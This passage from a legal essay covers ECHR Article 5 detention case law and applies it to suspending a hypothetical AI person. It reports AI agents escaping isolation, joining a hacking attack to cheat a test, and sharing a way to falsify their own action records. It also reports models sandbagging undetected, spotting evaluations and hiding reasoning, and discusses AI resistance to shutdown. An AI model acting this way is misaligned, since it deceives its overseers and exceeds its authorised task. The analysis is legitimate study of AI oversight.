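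The Court applied its conditions less strictly than it worded them. The Danish statute named no particular offence, so the Court found suitable ones in other laws, such as the ban on taking part in public fights. The "victims" were whoever was in the two squares at the time. The officer who detained V. and A. stood by his report that he had heard them give orders, but in court he could no longer remember the orders. This detention differs most clearly from Guzzardi's in its length, because the risk that a group of football supporters will start a fight may last only an evening, while a man's supposed propensity to crime has no natural end.

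Judges Vincent De Gaetano and Krzysztof Wojtyczek dissented. They argued that exceptions to personal liberty must be read strictly, and found the majority's insistence on flexibility "quite baffling". Article 5(3) gives everyone detained under sub-paragraph (c) a right to trial, so they thought the whole sub-paragraph concerned offences already committed or at least attempted. They considered the Danish statute too vague because it allowed detention for any risk to public order. They also asked why Denmark had not prosecuted the men, since its courts had found that they had instigated brawls.

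Their last question is the hardest to answer, because a prosecution would have given the men a proper chance to dispute the police's account. But a prosecution for incitement does not prevent a fight planned for the same night, and many legal systems would need new offences to cover such early stages of preparation. The judges accepted that consequence and noted that states can criminalise preparatory acts, or amend the Convention if it stops them from using legitimate measures.

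The ruling has already helped another government. In *Eiseman-Renyard v. the United Kingdom* (2019), the European Court of Human Rights found that the British courts had fairly balanced the applicants' right to liberty against the need to stop them from disturbing public order and endangering the public.

### German preventive detention before and after *M. v. Germany*

Germany, unlike Denmark, wanted to hold dangerous offenders for years after they had served their sentences. German criminal law uses sentences to punish guilt and a separate measure, preventive detention (*Sicherungsverwahrung*), to protect the public. Sub-paragraph (a) can cover preventive detention that a court orders as part of a conviction, even if the offender has no mental disorder.

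A German court convicted M., the applicant in *M. v. Germany* (2009), of attempted murder and robbery in 1986 and ordered his preventive detention. The law then limited a first period of such detention to ten years. Parliament abolished the limit in 1998, including for people already detained, so the authorities kept M. detained after his ten years ended in 2001.

The Court found violations of both Article 5(1) and Article 7(1), which forbids a heavier penalty than the one that applied when the offence was committed. The extension lacked a sufficient causal link to M.'s conviction, because the court that convicted him could have ordered no more than ten years. Article 5(1)(c) did not apply, since nobody could say when, where or against whom he might offend. The Court also treated the detention as a penalty, although German law did not classify it as one. M. had been held in a separate wing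 of an ordinary prison, and a mental disorder was not a condition of his detention.

Other detainees could now make the same argument. On 4 May 2011, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court declared the existing rules on preventive detention unconstitutional but did not order everyone's release. Until parliament passed a new law, courts could extend the detention of people like M. only if two conditions were met. According to the European Court of Human Rights' summary in a related case, the person had to be highly likely to commit the gravest violent or sexual crimes, and had to have a mental disorder as defined by a recent statute, the Therapy Detention Act.

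The second condition meant that sub-paragraph (e) could cover these cases. Germany also spent more than €200 million on new detention centres with therapeutic staff, and a law that took effect in June 2013 separated preventive detention more clearly from imprisonment.

### *Ilnseher v. Germany*

The Grand Chamber examined the new system in *Ilnseher v. Germany* (2018). In 1997, at nineteen, Daniel Ilnseher killed a woman jogging in a forest. A court found that he had acted for sexual gratification and was fully responsible for the crime. It sentenced him to ten years under the law on young offenders, which did not then allow preventive detention.

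A law allowing Ilnseher's preventive detention took effect on 12 July 2008. Five days later, when he had served his sentence, the authorities kept him in custody. The Federal Constitutional Court quashed the first order for his preventive detention in 2011. After 24 days of hearings, a regional court made a new order in August 2012, this time on the basis that he had a mental disorder, sexual sadism. Germany conceded that his detention in an ordinary prison from May 2011 to June 2013 had violated the Convention. The Grand Chamber therefore considered only his detention at a new centre in Straubing, from June 2013 to September 2014.

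The Court agreed that neither (a) nor (c) could justify the detention. His conviction had not included preventive detention, and his possible future crimes were not specific enough. But it found that he was a person of unsound mind under sub-paragraph (e):

- Two outside psychiatrists had examined the question. One was convinced that he still had the disorder, and the other said more cautiously that he had certainly had it in 2005 and that it was unlikely to have disappeared.
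- A disorder can be serious enough under the Convention even if it did not reduce the person's criminal responsibility.
- The experts at his trial had not diagnosed the disorder, but he had concealed his motives then and admitted his violent fantasies only in 2005 and 2006.
- There was a high risk that he would commit another sexual murder, and the German courts did not consider any milder measure sufficient.
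- Straubing offered him individual therapy, so it was a suitable institution, although he did not accept any of the treatment until after the period under review.

The Court also decided that his detention was no longer a penalty, so Article 7 did not forbid it. The new order allowed his detention only because of his disorder, and its main purpose was now treatment. The Court considered that this had "erased" the punitive element, even though a criminal court had made the order and set no maximum length. Ordinary preventive detention of offenders without a disorder was still a penalty, even in the new buildings.

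### Whether Germany had only changed the label

The European Prison Litigation Network, which intervened in the case, told the Court that Germany had designed the new law to get around *M. v. Germany* by moving the same detention into sub-paragraph (e). The detainees were still convicted offenders whom criminal courts had sent to centres on prison grounds after their sentences. Before the ruling, Strasbourg Observers (2017) likewise argued that the detention remained a penalty and fell outside sub-paragraph (e).

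Judge Paulo Pinto de Albuquerque, joined by Judge Dmitry Dedov, dissented. His opinion begins with the history of preventive detention, which entered German criminal law in 1933 under the Nazis. Judge Linos-Alexandre Sicilianos dissented only in part. He accepted the finding on Article 5 and considered the improved conditions of detention decisive, along with Ilnseher's disorder and continuing danger.

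The facts of Ilnseher's own case weaken the charge of relabelling. He had described his fantasies to experts years before German law required a disorder, so the courts did not invent the diagnosis to fit the new rule. The new centre was also more than a renamed prison wing. It had 71 staff for at most 84 detainees, although Ilnseher pointed out that only 13 of the new posts were for therapists and medical staff.

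The charge is stronger against the system as a whole. Germany started with prisoners it considered too dangerous to release and asked which of them had a disorder, rather than starting with people who needed treatment. In earlier cases the Court had suggested that the German term for mental disorder might be wider than "unsound mind", and in *Ilnseher* it left that to be checked case by case. It was reassured that Germany had released a considerable number of detainees since *M. v. Germany*, which suggested that the German courts were assessing people individually. The releases are some evidence that the diagnosis makes a difference, but they do not show that the remaining detainees were diagnosed correctly.

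The result is also uncomfortable for anyone who thinks detention should depend only on how dangerous a person is. If two men have served their sentences and are equally likely to kill, Germany may begin to detain the one with a serious disorder but must release the other, unless his original sentence provided for preventive detention.

### The objection that the category discriminates

Disability-rights advocates also object to that difference, but they question why the law may detain one man on the basis of a diagnosis, rather than why the healthy man goes free. Article 14 of the United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted in 2006, provides that "the existence of a disability shall in no case justify a deprivation of liberty". Under the treaty, disabilities include long-term mental impairments.

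In its 2015 guidelines on Article 14, the UN committee that monitors the treaty rejected the argument that states detain people because they are dangerous, not because they are disabled. In the committee's view, a law that requires both a disability and a danger still discriminates, because it does not apply to equally dangerous people without a disability. The committee also pointed out that the negotiating states had considered banning only detention based "solely" on disability, but decided against adding that word.

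On this reading, the Winterwerp criteria are discriminatory because the first requires a mental disorder. The Grand Chamber acknowledged the conflict in *Rooman v. Belgium* (2019), which made therapy a condition of lawful detention, and said that Article 5, as currently interpreted, does not contain the prohibition the committee proposes. The Court could hardly have found one without disregarding the words "persons of unsound mind" in the treaty it applies. Not all UN bodies share the committee's view. In 2014 the Human Rights Committee, which monitors a different treaty, said that disability alone cannot justify detention but accepted detention that is necessary and proportionate to prevent serious harm.

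The same disagreement has delayed a new European treaty. The Council of Europe, the Court's parent organisation, has been drafting a protocol to its 1997 convention on biomedicine that would cover involuntary placement and treatment in mental health care. Supporters want common safeguards for as long as states use compulsion. Opponents believe the protocol would make compulsion look legitimate, and the Council's Parliamentary Assembly called for the draft to be withdrawn in 2016 and 2019. In 2022 the governments postponed their decision and asked for a recommendation on voluntary care first.

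Scholars also disagree. Tina Minkowitz, a lawyer who took part in the negotiations on the UN treaty, argues that states must abolish psychiatric detention. Melvyn Freeman and colleagues warned in *The Lancet Psychiatry* in 2015 that the committee's approach to mental capacity and compulsory care could endanger the health, lives and even liberty of the people it is meant to protect. The psychiatrist George Szmukler accepts much of the committee's criticism but not its absolute ban. He and the lawyer John Dawson have proposed a single law for physical and mental illness, under which involuntary treatment would depend on whether patients can make the decision themselves. Szmukler also argues that a state should apply the same rules to everyone who poses the same risk to others.

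Treating dangerous people equally, whether or not they have a mental disorder, could mean detaining all of them or none. Detaining all of them is close to what Italy wanted in *Guzzardi*, and Article 5 rules it out. Detaining none would oblige states to release people like Ilnseher, which few governments would accept. The best defence of the present distinction is that a state can offer treatment to someone with a disorder, and the treatment may end the detention. *Rooman* is therefore important, because a state that detains people for their disorder without treating it is detaining them only because they are dangerous. The defence is much weaker for people whom treatment is unlikely to help, but the Court still allows states to detain them.

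## Would suspending an AI be a deprivation of liberty?

Under Article 5, danger alone does not justify detention, but the article protects only those who have a right to liberty. No AI system has that right today. If a European government ordered a company to stop running a dangerous system, the company could bring a complaint about its property, but nobody could bring one on behalf of the system.

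### Who can hold the right to liberty

Article 1 of the Convention requires states to secure its rights to "everyone within their jurisdiction", and "everyone" is not limited to human beings. Under Article 34, the European Court of Human Rights may hear complaints from "any person, non-governmental organisation or group of individuals", including private companies. The Court's *Guide on Business and Human Rights* (2026) gives the example of a company registered in Panama that complained about slow commercial litigation in Romania.

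But a company does not hold every Convention right. Dopplinger (2021) explains in *Legal Persons as Bearers of Rights Under the ECHR* that the meaning of "everyone" changes from article to article. A company can rely on the rights to property, a fair trial, free expression and even respect for its home, because it can exercise them. The right to life, the prohibition of torture and the right to marry do not apply to it.

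By the same reasoning, a company has no right to liberty. According to the European Court of Human Rights' guide to Article 5, the article concerns "the physical liberty of the person", and a company has no body to lock up. The police can detain its directors, but the directors have their own right to liberty.

Giving an AI the legal status of a company would therefore not bring it under Article 5. The AI might own property and sue over it, but a state could still suspend the AI without depriving anyone of liberty. For Article 5 to apply, the law would have to treat the AI as a natural person, as it does human beings.

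The Court could in theory read "everyone" to include AIs, since it treats the Convention as a living instrument. But as Dopplinger notes, the Court has described the right to life as "an inalienable attribute of human beings", and recognising a new kind of person would be a far bigger step than updating the meaning of "unsound mind". A state that wanted AI persons would probably have to create them by legislation.

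### American laws against AI personhood

According to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026), Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have banned legal personhood for AI, and legislators in twelve states have introduced such bills since 2022. The early bills mainly responded to campaigns for the rights of animals and nature, and AI was almost an afterthought. Idaho's statute, reproduced in *Idaho Legislation*, denies personhood to "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects", while preserving the status of existing companies.

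The Utah Code's *Legal Personhood* (2024) is more thorough. It forbids courts and legislators to grant or recognise legal personhood for AI, plants, weather and astronomical objects, among other things. Because it defines legal personhood as the rights and obligations of either an individual or any other legal person, it rules out company-like status for an AI as well as human-like status. Tennessee's law of April 2026 instead changes the definition of "person" in the state's code, which, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy, no longer includes AI, algorithms, software, computer hardware or any type of machine.

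These bans change little for now, since AI systems had no rights to lose. According to AI Frontiers, their main effect will be to stop judges from recognising AI personhood on their own initiative. The question of AI personhood could reach a court through a habeas corpus claim, like the one campaigners brought in Colorado to free five zoo elephants. The state's Supreme Court rejected that claim 6–0, the ABA Journal reported, because an elephant is not a person and so cannot bring one. A court in a state without a ban could at least consider the same argument for an AI, but Utah's statute already rules it out.

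Critics consider the bans premature. According to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), none of them expires or provides for scientific review, although 582 surveyed AI researchers gave a median chance of 25 to 30 per cent that AI systems will have some form of inner experience within a decade. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal rights group, has sued Utah, arguing that its law violates the state constitution's separation of powers. The Regulatory Review reported in June 2026 that the case was still pending.

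### R, an imaginary AI person

These American laws do not bind any European state. Suppose a European state recognised some AI systems as persons and gave them a right to liberty copied from Article 5, with the same six exceptions. No state has such a law, so any account of how it would work relies on analogy.

Suppose also that one of these AI persons is R, a system that runs on a single dedicated machine. R once entered an outside company's computer system without permission. A regulator then instructed R to announce its network access, keep its logs switched on and attend a weekly evaluation. R missed five of the first nine evaluations, which matches Eie Enhorn's attendance before his isolation. The regulator suspended R for 90 days, then renewed the suspension twice on the basis of a report from R's developer, for 180 days each time, bringing the total to 450 days.

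### An argument for the off-switch and against deletion

Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, argue that a state could recognise AI persons and still insist on being able to stop them. They do not want rights for present systems, which in their view do not qualify, and they accept that a ban on building more advanced ones may be the better plan. Their argument has four steps:

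1. An AI person would have a fundamental right to continued existence, comparable to the human right to life. It would protect the system against permanent deletion and against the loss of its persistent state or its single identity.
2. Suspension preserves the system's weights (the parameters it learned in training) and its current state, so it does not infringe that right. It limits only liberty, which they define as "the right to be active in the world".
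3. States already limit people's liberty to protect others, for instance through quarantine, psychiatric commitment and pre-trial detention, as long as they follow due process.
4. A state must choose the least restrictive measure that is adequate. Suspension is adequate in almost every case, so deletion would be hard to justify.

They conclude that rights for AI would permit an off-switch but obstruct a kill-switch. They mainly analyse US law, because many leading AI companies are incorporated in the US. They cite *Winterwerp* in a single footnote and do not discuss *Enhorn*, so it is unclear how well their argument would work under a law based on Article 5.

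Alexander and Simon present the first step as a working hypothesis, based on what makes something a person. Their possible criteria are reasoning, autonomy, an identity that persists over time, sentience or consciousness, a robust inclination to act morally, and the ability to keep promises. If a lasting identity is part of what makes an AI a person, then plausibly the law should protect that identity from destruction.

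The moral criteria are more troublesome because human rights law does not make personhood depend on good character. Michele Guzzardi was still a person when the Italian authorities suspected him of belonging to the mafia. Alexander and Simon, however, say that a system which is essentially impossible to align with human values would probably not qualify as a person, so the law would not prevent it from being switched off. If good character were a condition of personhood, a regulator could treat R's intrusion as proof that R had never been a person, and R would have no right to challenge its 450 days of suspension. Alexander and Simon do say that a state cannot end a natural person's personhood by withdrawing recognition. A law based on Article 5 would have to apply that principle to AI persons who misbehave, since they would need its protection.

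### Whether a stopped system has lost its liberty

Alexander and Simon compare suspension to dreamless sleep and consider it milder, because people age while they sleep. If R experiences nothing while suspended, it might seem to lose nothing that a right to liberty protects.

The Court's test for human beings does not support that conclusion, because neither confinement nor lack of consent depends on the detainee's awareness. In *Martinez Fernandez v. Hungary* (2025), the patient's sedation made the Court more concerned about her detention. If Article 5 protected only people aware of their detention, a government could avoid its requirements by sedating prisoners.

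A better objection is that Article 5 protects physical liberty. R's machine stays in the same place whether or not it is running, and R could never walk away from it. On a literal reading, only a mobile robot could be deprived of liberty. Alexander and Simon avoid this problem by defining liberty as the right to be active, but their definition is broader than Article 5. A state that bans someone from the internet makes that person less active and may violate other rights, but it does not detain them.

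The Court usually asks about control, isolation and social contact, which suggests a narrower definition. Requiring R to announce its network access would be comparable to a restriction on movement. Running R in a sealed environment, where it could think but reach nobody, would be much closer to detention. Suspension goes further by also stopping R's thinking, so it would be strange for the law to cover the sealed environment but not suspension.

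Whether a suspension deprives R of its liberty also depends on how long it lasts. Alexander and Simon point out that digital systems pause constantly between the ticks of their internal clocks, and describe an off-switch as a longer-than-usual pause. A short stop for maintenance would not be a deprivation of liberty, but a 90-day suspension clearly could be.

R's consent might change the answer, but it would be difficult to assess. A developer could train a system to accept any suspension, so its agreement might reflect its training more than its interests. Alexander and Simon cite a related concern from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who writes in a 2026 draft of his book *Humanlike* that designing persons to value their lives lightly "arguably makes things worse, not better". The Court is already wary of finding that human beings have consented to detention, and a law for AI persons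 would need to be at least as cautious about consent that somebody else had built in.

### Lost time and broken promises

Alexander and Simon claim that a suspended system does not give up future opportunities. This is probably true of its lifespan. Someone who spends seven years in detention has seven fewer years to live, while R might run for just as long after its restart as it would have without the suspension.

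But many opportunities depend on the date. If R had agreed to finish a piece of work within six months, a 450-day suspension would make it miss the deadline. The people it worked with might move away, die or replace it with a newer system, and its knowledge would be out of date. Alexander and Simon themselves treat the ability to keep promises as a possible criterion of personhood, and a suspended system cannot keep any promise that falls due before its restart.

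These losses are real, although smaller than those of a human prisoner, who also suffers during the detention. Suspension is therefore easier to justify than imprisonment, other things being equal, but it still does harm. A regulator that thought suspension harmless would have little reason to ask whether R still needed to be stopped.

### When suspension becomes deletion

Alexander and Simon acknowledge that a suspension is equivalent to deletion if it becomes permanent. They suggest that the right to continued existence may therefore require regular reviews, at which the government would have to justify extending the suspension.

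They do not say when a suspension becomes permanent, and that moment is hard to identify. R's data still exist after each renewal, so even after fifty years the regulator could say that it has deleted nothing and could restart R tomorrow. A fixed maximum term would prevent this, but it would also require the regulator to restart a system even if it was still dangerous.

*Johnson v. the United Kingdom* (1997) offers a more flexible approach. The Court accepted a delay in releasing the patient but objected that nothing ensured the delay would end. By analogy, a suspension would amount to deletion once the authorities had no realistic conditions for a restart, or had set conditions that neither R nor anyone acting for it could meet. R's suspension has not clearly reached that point after 450 days. But if the developer's report does not explain what would have to change before R could run again,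 a third renewal would be hard to distinguish from a decision never to restart it.

A restart may also fail to reverse the suspension. Alexander and Simon suggest that mandatory treatment for a dangerous AI could be retraining, which changes the weights. If the changes were extensive, the restarted system might not be R in any sense that the right to continued existence protects. Alexander and Simon note that Schwitzgebel calls this kind of intervention "brainwashing", but they think some forms of re-education might not count as brainwashing.

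Preserving the data is at least partly practical. Alexander and Simon report that in November 2025 the AI company Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of all the models it releases publicly or uses significantly within the company, for at least as long as it exists. This is evidence that storage is affordable, but it does not show that any model has a right to be stored. As they describe it, the commitment covers only weights, whereas an AI person's memories and unfinished projects might be stored separately from its weights. If the law protected continued existence, the state would also need a plan for R's data in case R's developer went bankrupt.

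### A model, a running copy or a machine

R runs on one machine, so it is easy to say who has been suspended. This is harder with present systems. A language model is a single set of weights, but a company can run many copies of it at once on different servers, and most copies exist only briefly. Alexander and Simon consider it unresolved which of these, if any, could be a person.

If the right belonged to the model, stopping one copy would not deprive the model of liberty while other copies kept running. But a regulator suspending the model because of what one copy had done would have to stop every copy, including those that had done nothing wrong. That could still be reasonable if the danger came from the shared weights, which would make every copy a risk.

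If each running copy had the right, ordinary use would become almost impossible. Closing a conversation might count as a deprivation of liberty, and erasing its record might count as deletion. A company could also quickly create any number of new right-holders. AI Frontiers raises a similar worry about voting: a company that could copy its digital "persons" might gain enormous political influence.

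A right attached to a machine would be easier to administer, but a machine can run different software from one day to the next. Alexander and Simon suggest that the clearest candidates would be robots whose hardware contains their long-term memory, does all of their thinking and nobody else's, and cannot be backed up. But suspending such a robot would be riskier. If R could not be backed up, its stored hardware would hold the only copy of it, and a failed component could accidentally delete R during a lawful suspension. The state would then need a duty to look after the machine, much as it must look after prisoners' health.

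### Whether a non-derogable right can be balanced

Alexander and Simon describe the right to continued existence as something like a non-derogable right, but also say that a court could infringe it to protect human safety if it followed the right procedure. Part of the apparent contradiction comes from the word "derogation", which under Article 15 of the Convention means suspending certain obligations during a war or another emergency that threatens the life of the nation. A non-derogable right can still have exceptions. The right to life, for example, does not prevent the police from using lethal force when absolutely necessary to defend someone from unlawful violence.

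A right to continued existence could have the same exception, allowing the authorities to delete R if it was attacking people and nothing less would stop it in time. According to Alexander and Simon, Schwitzgebel takes a similar position and would allow the deletion of a possible person only "in an emergency with other lives at stake". AI persons would have much weaker protection if the authorities had a general power to delete them after a fair hearing. Alexander and Simon do not rule out deletion as a punishment for grave crimes in some jurisdictions, but they compare it to the death penalty, which Protocol No. 13 to the Convention abolishes in all circumstances.

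Alexander and Simon's treatment of liberty is harder to reconcile with European law. They call liberty a "derogable right" that states routinely restrict, but ordinary quarantine and psychiatric detention are lawful without a derogation because they fall within one of the six grounds for detention in Article 5. To illustrate how courts balance rights, Alexander and Simon cite *Von Hannover v. Germany*, in which the Court weighed a celebrity's privacy against press freedom. Courts normally balance rights this way under Articles 8 and 10, but after *Merabishvili v. Georgia* (2017), balancing cannot justify a detention that falls outside the Article 5 grounds.

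Due process alone would therefore not make R's suspension lawful. Guzzardi's confinement violated Article 5 even though a court had ordered it. Under a law copied from Article 5, the regulator would have to show, for example, that R had been convicted of an offence or fitted one of the descriptions in sub-paragraph (e).

### Would rights make the switch harder to use?

Many people who work on AI safety fear that any such law would be dangerous. Alexander and Simon name several prominent critics: the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the historian Yuval Harari, the technology executive Mustafa Suleyman and the physicist Max Tegmark. By their account, these critics worry that rights would make it illegal to switch off a system that becomes too powerful or pursues the wrong goals. The title of Bengio's January 2026 article describes demands for AI rights as "a huge mistake". Alexander and Simon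 also list Mark Brakel, writing for the Future of Life Institute, among those who expect rights to make AI harder to govern.

AI Frontiers opposes the American bans but takes part of this concern seriously. A powerful AI could use rights to own property, make contracts or control companies to gain wealth and political influence at everyone else's expense. This is a good reason to be careful about granting those rights, but a weaker objection to a right to liberty alone, which would not let R own anything.

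The fear of delay is more relevant, because a dangerous system might do great harm during legal proceedings. Alexander and Simon would let the authorities stop the system first and review the decision afterwards. The European cases also allow for urgency, as in *X v. the United Kingdom* (1981), where a patient was suddenly recalled to hospital.

Alexander and Simon go too far, however, when they say that the law "imposes no substantive obstacles" to an off-switch. If R had the equivalent of the Article 5(4) right, a judge who found its suspension unlawful would have to order a restart, even if some experts still thought R dangerous. The critics are right that this adds risk, but the purpose of the right is to make such orders possible, because a court that could never order a restart could not protect R from a regulator's mistake.

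Defenders of AI rights reply that systems without rights may be more dangerous. Alexander and Simon argue that an advanced system would have more reason to resist being switched off if its owner could delete it at will. With a credible guarantee that suspension was reversible and limited in time, it would have less to lose by cooperating. They suggest that suspending a cooperative system would be much safer than suspending one that resists.

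Salib and Goldstein also argue that rights could reduce conflict, but they focus on property and contracts, which would give an AI something to lose by breaking the law. Alexander and Simon describe this proposal as a form of corporate personhood. It would not prevent an AI from being shut down, since a state can dissolve the companies it creates. For the same reason, it would give an AI little security. Alexander and Simon quote Schwitzgebel's objection that corporate status "barely touches the problem of slavery and murder".

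The argument from cooperation depends on how AI systems would respond to legal guarantees, and there is little evidence on this. AI Frontiers, which is sympathetic to the argument, says much more work is needed to find out whether legal incentives would influence an AI's behaviour at all. A guarantee would help only if the system believed it and cared about being restarted. It would not restrain a system whose goals could not be delayed, or one that expected to win.

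## Could an AI meet the Winterwerp criteria?

Under a law copied from Article 5, the regulator that suspended R would have to name one of the article's six grounds. It could not simply argue that R is dangerous, because the Court rejected that argument in *Guzzardi v. Italy* (1980). No court has applied any of the six grounds to an AI.

Sub-paragraphs (a) and (c) do not help the regulator much. No court has convicted R of breaking into the outside company's system. The regulator could hold R on suspicion of that offence, but only to bring it before a judge, and a general fear that R will do something similar is not specific enough. Sub-paragraph (b), which covers detention to make someone fulfil a legal obligation, looks more promising because R skipped evaluations that it had to attend. But R could not attend an evaluation while suspended.

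That leaves sub-paragraph (e), on disorder and disease, or a new ground.

### Disorder, contagion or a new ground

The regulator could treat misalignment as a mental disorder. A system is misaligned if it pursues aims that its makers or the law did not intend. But *Winterwerp* bars detaining people merely for deviating from society's norms, and a developer's specification is a weaker standard than those norms, since one company wrote it and can rewrite it. Departing from a specification is therefore not by itself a disorder. For example, if R's developer had told it to obey every order, R would depart from its specification by refusing to help with a fraud.

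Companies' measures of misalignment do not solve this problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on a model that the American company released in September 2026, grades misaligned behaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 is behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. This standard is sensible for a product, but it measures users' disapproval rather than illness in the model.

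A state could still cite *K.A. v. Austria* (2026), in which the Court accepted a diagnosis that matched no category in the psychiatric manuals. But that case involved more than ten years of violence, whereas R broke into one system. An expert would have to identify a lasting fault in how R forms or controls its aims, show that the fault caused the intrusion, and explain why it is a disorder rather than a bad decision.

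An incident in July 2026 illustrates how hard that last step is. AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking problems broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined the agents' written reasoning and found that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined anyway because they expected it to help their group cheat on the test and were generally inclined to help their peers. A person who reasoned this way would normally be sent to a criminal court rather than a psychiatrist.

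Contagion describes part of that incident better. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them used an unsanctioned message board and about 700 joined the attack. Some agents developed a way to falsify the records of their own actions and posted it on the board. About 7 per cent of the agents in the investigators' sample eventually used it. If the law treated this as an infection, a regulator could isolate a system without making a claim about its mind. But the agents passed on information and requests, which a narrow reading of "infectious diseases" would not cover. A system that planted self-copying malicious code in other systems would be a closer match. Nothing suggests that R passed anything harmful to anyone.

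The third option is to legislate. Alexander and Simon suggest that elements of commitment and quarantine law might be combined into a "new, bespoke system for dangerous AI persons". A state could do this with an ordinary statute, because the Convention does not protect AIs and so would not need amending. This is the best of the three options because judges would not have to treat an AI as mentally ill or infectious. It is also the easiest to abuse. A ground that covered any "dangerous AI" would give the state the general power that the Court refused Italy. To avoid that, the statute would have to require a lasting fault, reliable evidence of it, and a danger serious enough to justify suspension, and end the suspension once these conditions no longer held. Those are essentially the Winterwerp criteria, so R's case should be tested against them whether the state chooses the first option or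 the third.

### Who would take the doctor's place?

The first criterion requires objective expertise. Outside evaluators could provide it by observing an AI person in test situations, and auditors could examine its records after an incident. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside a model, might eventually offer more direct evidence, closer to a blood test, but Alexander and Simon describe interpretability as still in its infancy.

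The regulator relied on R's developer instead. *Winterwerp* seems to support this, because the European Court of Human Rights accepted the treating doctors' reports. But according to the judgment, treating doctors provided the evidence only for later court orders. Even under the old Dutch law, the medical declaration for a first order had to come from a doctor who did not work at the admitting hospital, and it could be no more than seven days old. The regulator has no such outside opinion on R, unless it can use the results of the four evaluations that R attended.

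A developer also has more at stake than a treating doctor. It may want R running again because R earns money, or want R to stay off because it has a newer product to sell. It may also share the blame for what R did, which is rarely true of a doctor whose patient has done harm. Wijk and colleagues report that many tasks in the hacking test in the Hugging Face incident could not be solved as intended. The test's creators put the share at roughly 30 to 40 per cent, and these tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat. If R broke into the outside system because its developer had given it a badly designed task, a report that blamed R's aims would protect the developer.

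A developer's report still has value. The developer usually knows the system best, and OpenAI's system card contains many findings that are unfavourable to its own product. But OpenAI also advertised Astra on its launch page as "our most aligned model" and supported the claim with a test it had built itself. A court should expect someone with no commercial interest in the result to check a developer's findings.

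### How reliable are AI evaluations?

The following studies are useful evidence of how well experts could assess a system like R, although none of the systems studied holds rights and nobody carried out the studies to decide whether to detain anyone.

In one of OpenAI's tests, models faced extremely hard hacking problems while a nearby server, which they were not supposed to attack, held a shortcut to the answer. At maximum reasoning effort, the older model GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on that server in 55.4 per cent of cases, while Astra never did. OpenAI warned that this result did not prove Astra would respect every limit elsewhere.

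The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, confirmed that the warning was necessary. It gave Astra simulated hacking problems in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked targets outside its task. Its methods included writing malicious code for an open-source project and inventing identities to deceive the project's developers. When the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, Astra attacked such targets in only 2 of 500 runs. These results don't contradict the developer's, because the two tests differ. But a regulator that had seen only the developer's test would have known only of runs in which Astra stayed within its task.

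Models can also notice that someone is testing them. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, worked on this problem with OpenAI in September 2025, and it was still unsolved a year later. Apollo then had three days to test Astra in six simulated environments. At a high effort setting, 41.1 per cent of Astra's samples included written reasoning that mentioned being evaluated, compared with 27.7 per cent for the older GPT-5.5. Astra's figure rose to 50.6 per cent at the maximum setting. Astra seldom misbehaved. In one task it falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. But Apollo concluded that these low rates were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment, because Astra so often recognised the test and the testing period was so short.

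This problem weakens the evidence a court could use against a system as well as the evidence in its favour. A system that suspects a test may behave well for that reason, or misbehave because it believes nothing around it is real. The Institute could not tell how far such a belief explained Astra's simulated attacks. It did not dismiss the attacks, because in earlier security incidents other companies' models had wrongly described real surroundings as simulated before going beyond their assigned tasks.

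Evaluators can learn more by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts, but this is becoming less informative. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra can control its chain of thought better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected. OpenAI concluded that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought. Psychiatrists have a similar problem with patients who hide their motives, as Daniel Ilnseher did for years, but they do not usually have to consider whether the patient believes the examination is real.

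The investigation of the Hugging Face attack gives an idea of how much time and access an independent opinion would require. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices, accepted no payment, and analysed about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI had originally invited them for two days and first gave them only about 285 records. Until their third visit, the investigators mistook "PHASEONE", the name of an agent that coordinated much of the work, for a stage of the agents' project. Their report would have repeated this mistake if they had stayed only two days.

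The investigators were only partly independent. OpenAI agreed the scope with them in advance and could remove non-public information from their report. The investigators also acknowledged that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future had influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stood by their conclusions. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to conduct, or at least review, investigations of the most serious incidents.

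Because the records were so long, Wijk and colleagues had to leave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Sol tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose record it was reading, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them. This matters for Alexander and Simon's proposal that a specialised AI without personhood should watch AI persons and quickly disable any that show signs of risk. A board of AI persons and humans would then review each case. Although the proposed monitor would be purpose-built, unlike Sol, the board would still need human experts to check its findings. Otherwise, the AI person's liberty would depend on evidence that nobody had verified.

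On this evidence, R's suspension does not meet the first criterion. The regulator had no expert report for the first 90 days. It cannot plead an emergency, because it had enough time to find an expert during about two months of weekly evaluations. For the renewals, it had only the developer's report. Such a report might be enough if outsiders had tested its conclusions, since the Court does not always require an outside expert. But this report was unchecked, came from a company with an interest in the outcome, and concerned a system with no earlier diagnosis. It falls well short of what the Court now expects before a state confines a human being.

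### A defect or a reason to stop the system

Even a reliable finding of misalignment may not justify stopping a system. The second criterion requires a disorder serious enough to warrant confinement, and most of the misalignment that evaluators find is minor. In a simulation, OpenAI had Astra complete the last step of 54,218 past tasks from its staff's use of its coding tool. An automated monitor flagged 13.62 per cent of the tasks at level 1 or 2. Such low-severity flags typically concern overstated confidence or exaggerated success. A developer should correct these defects, but exaggerating at work would not be grounds for confining a person.

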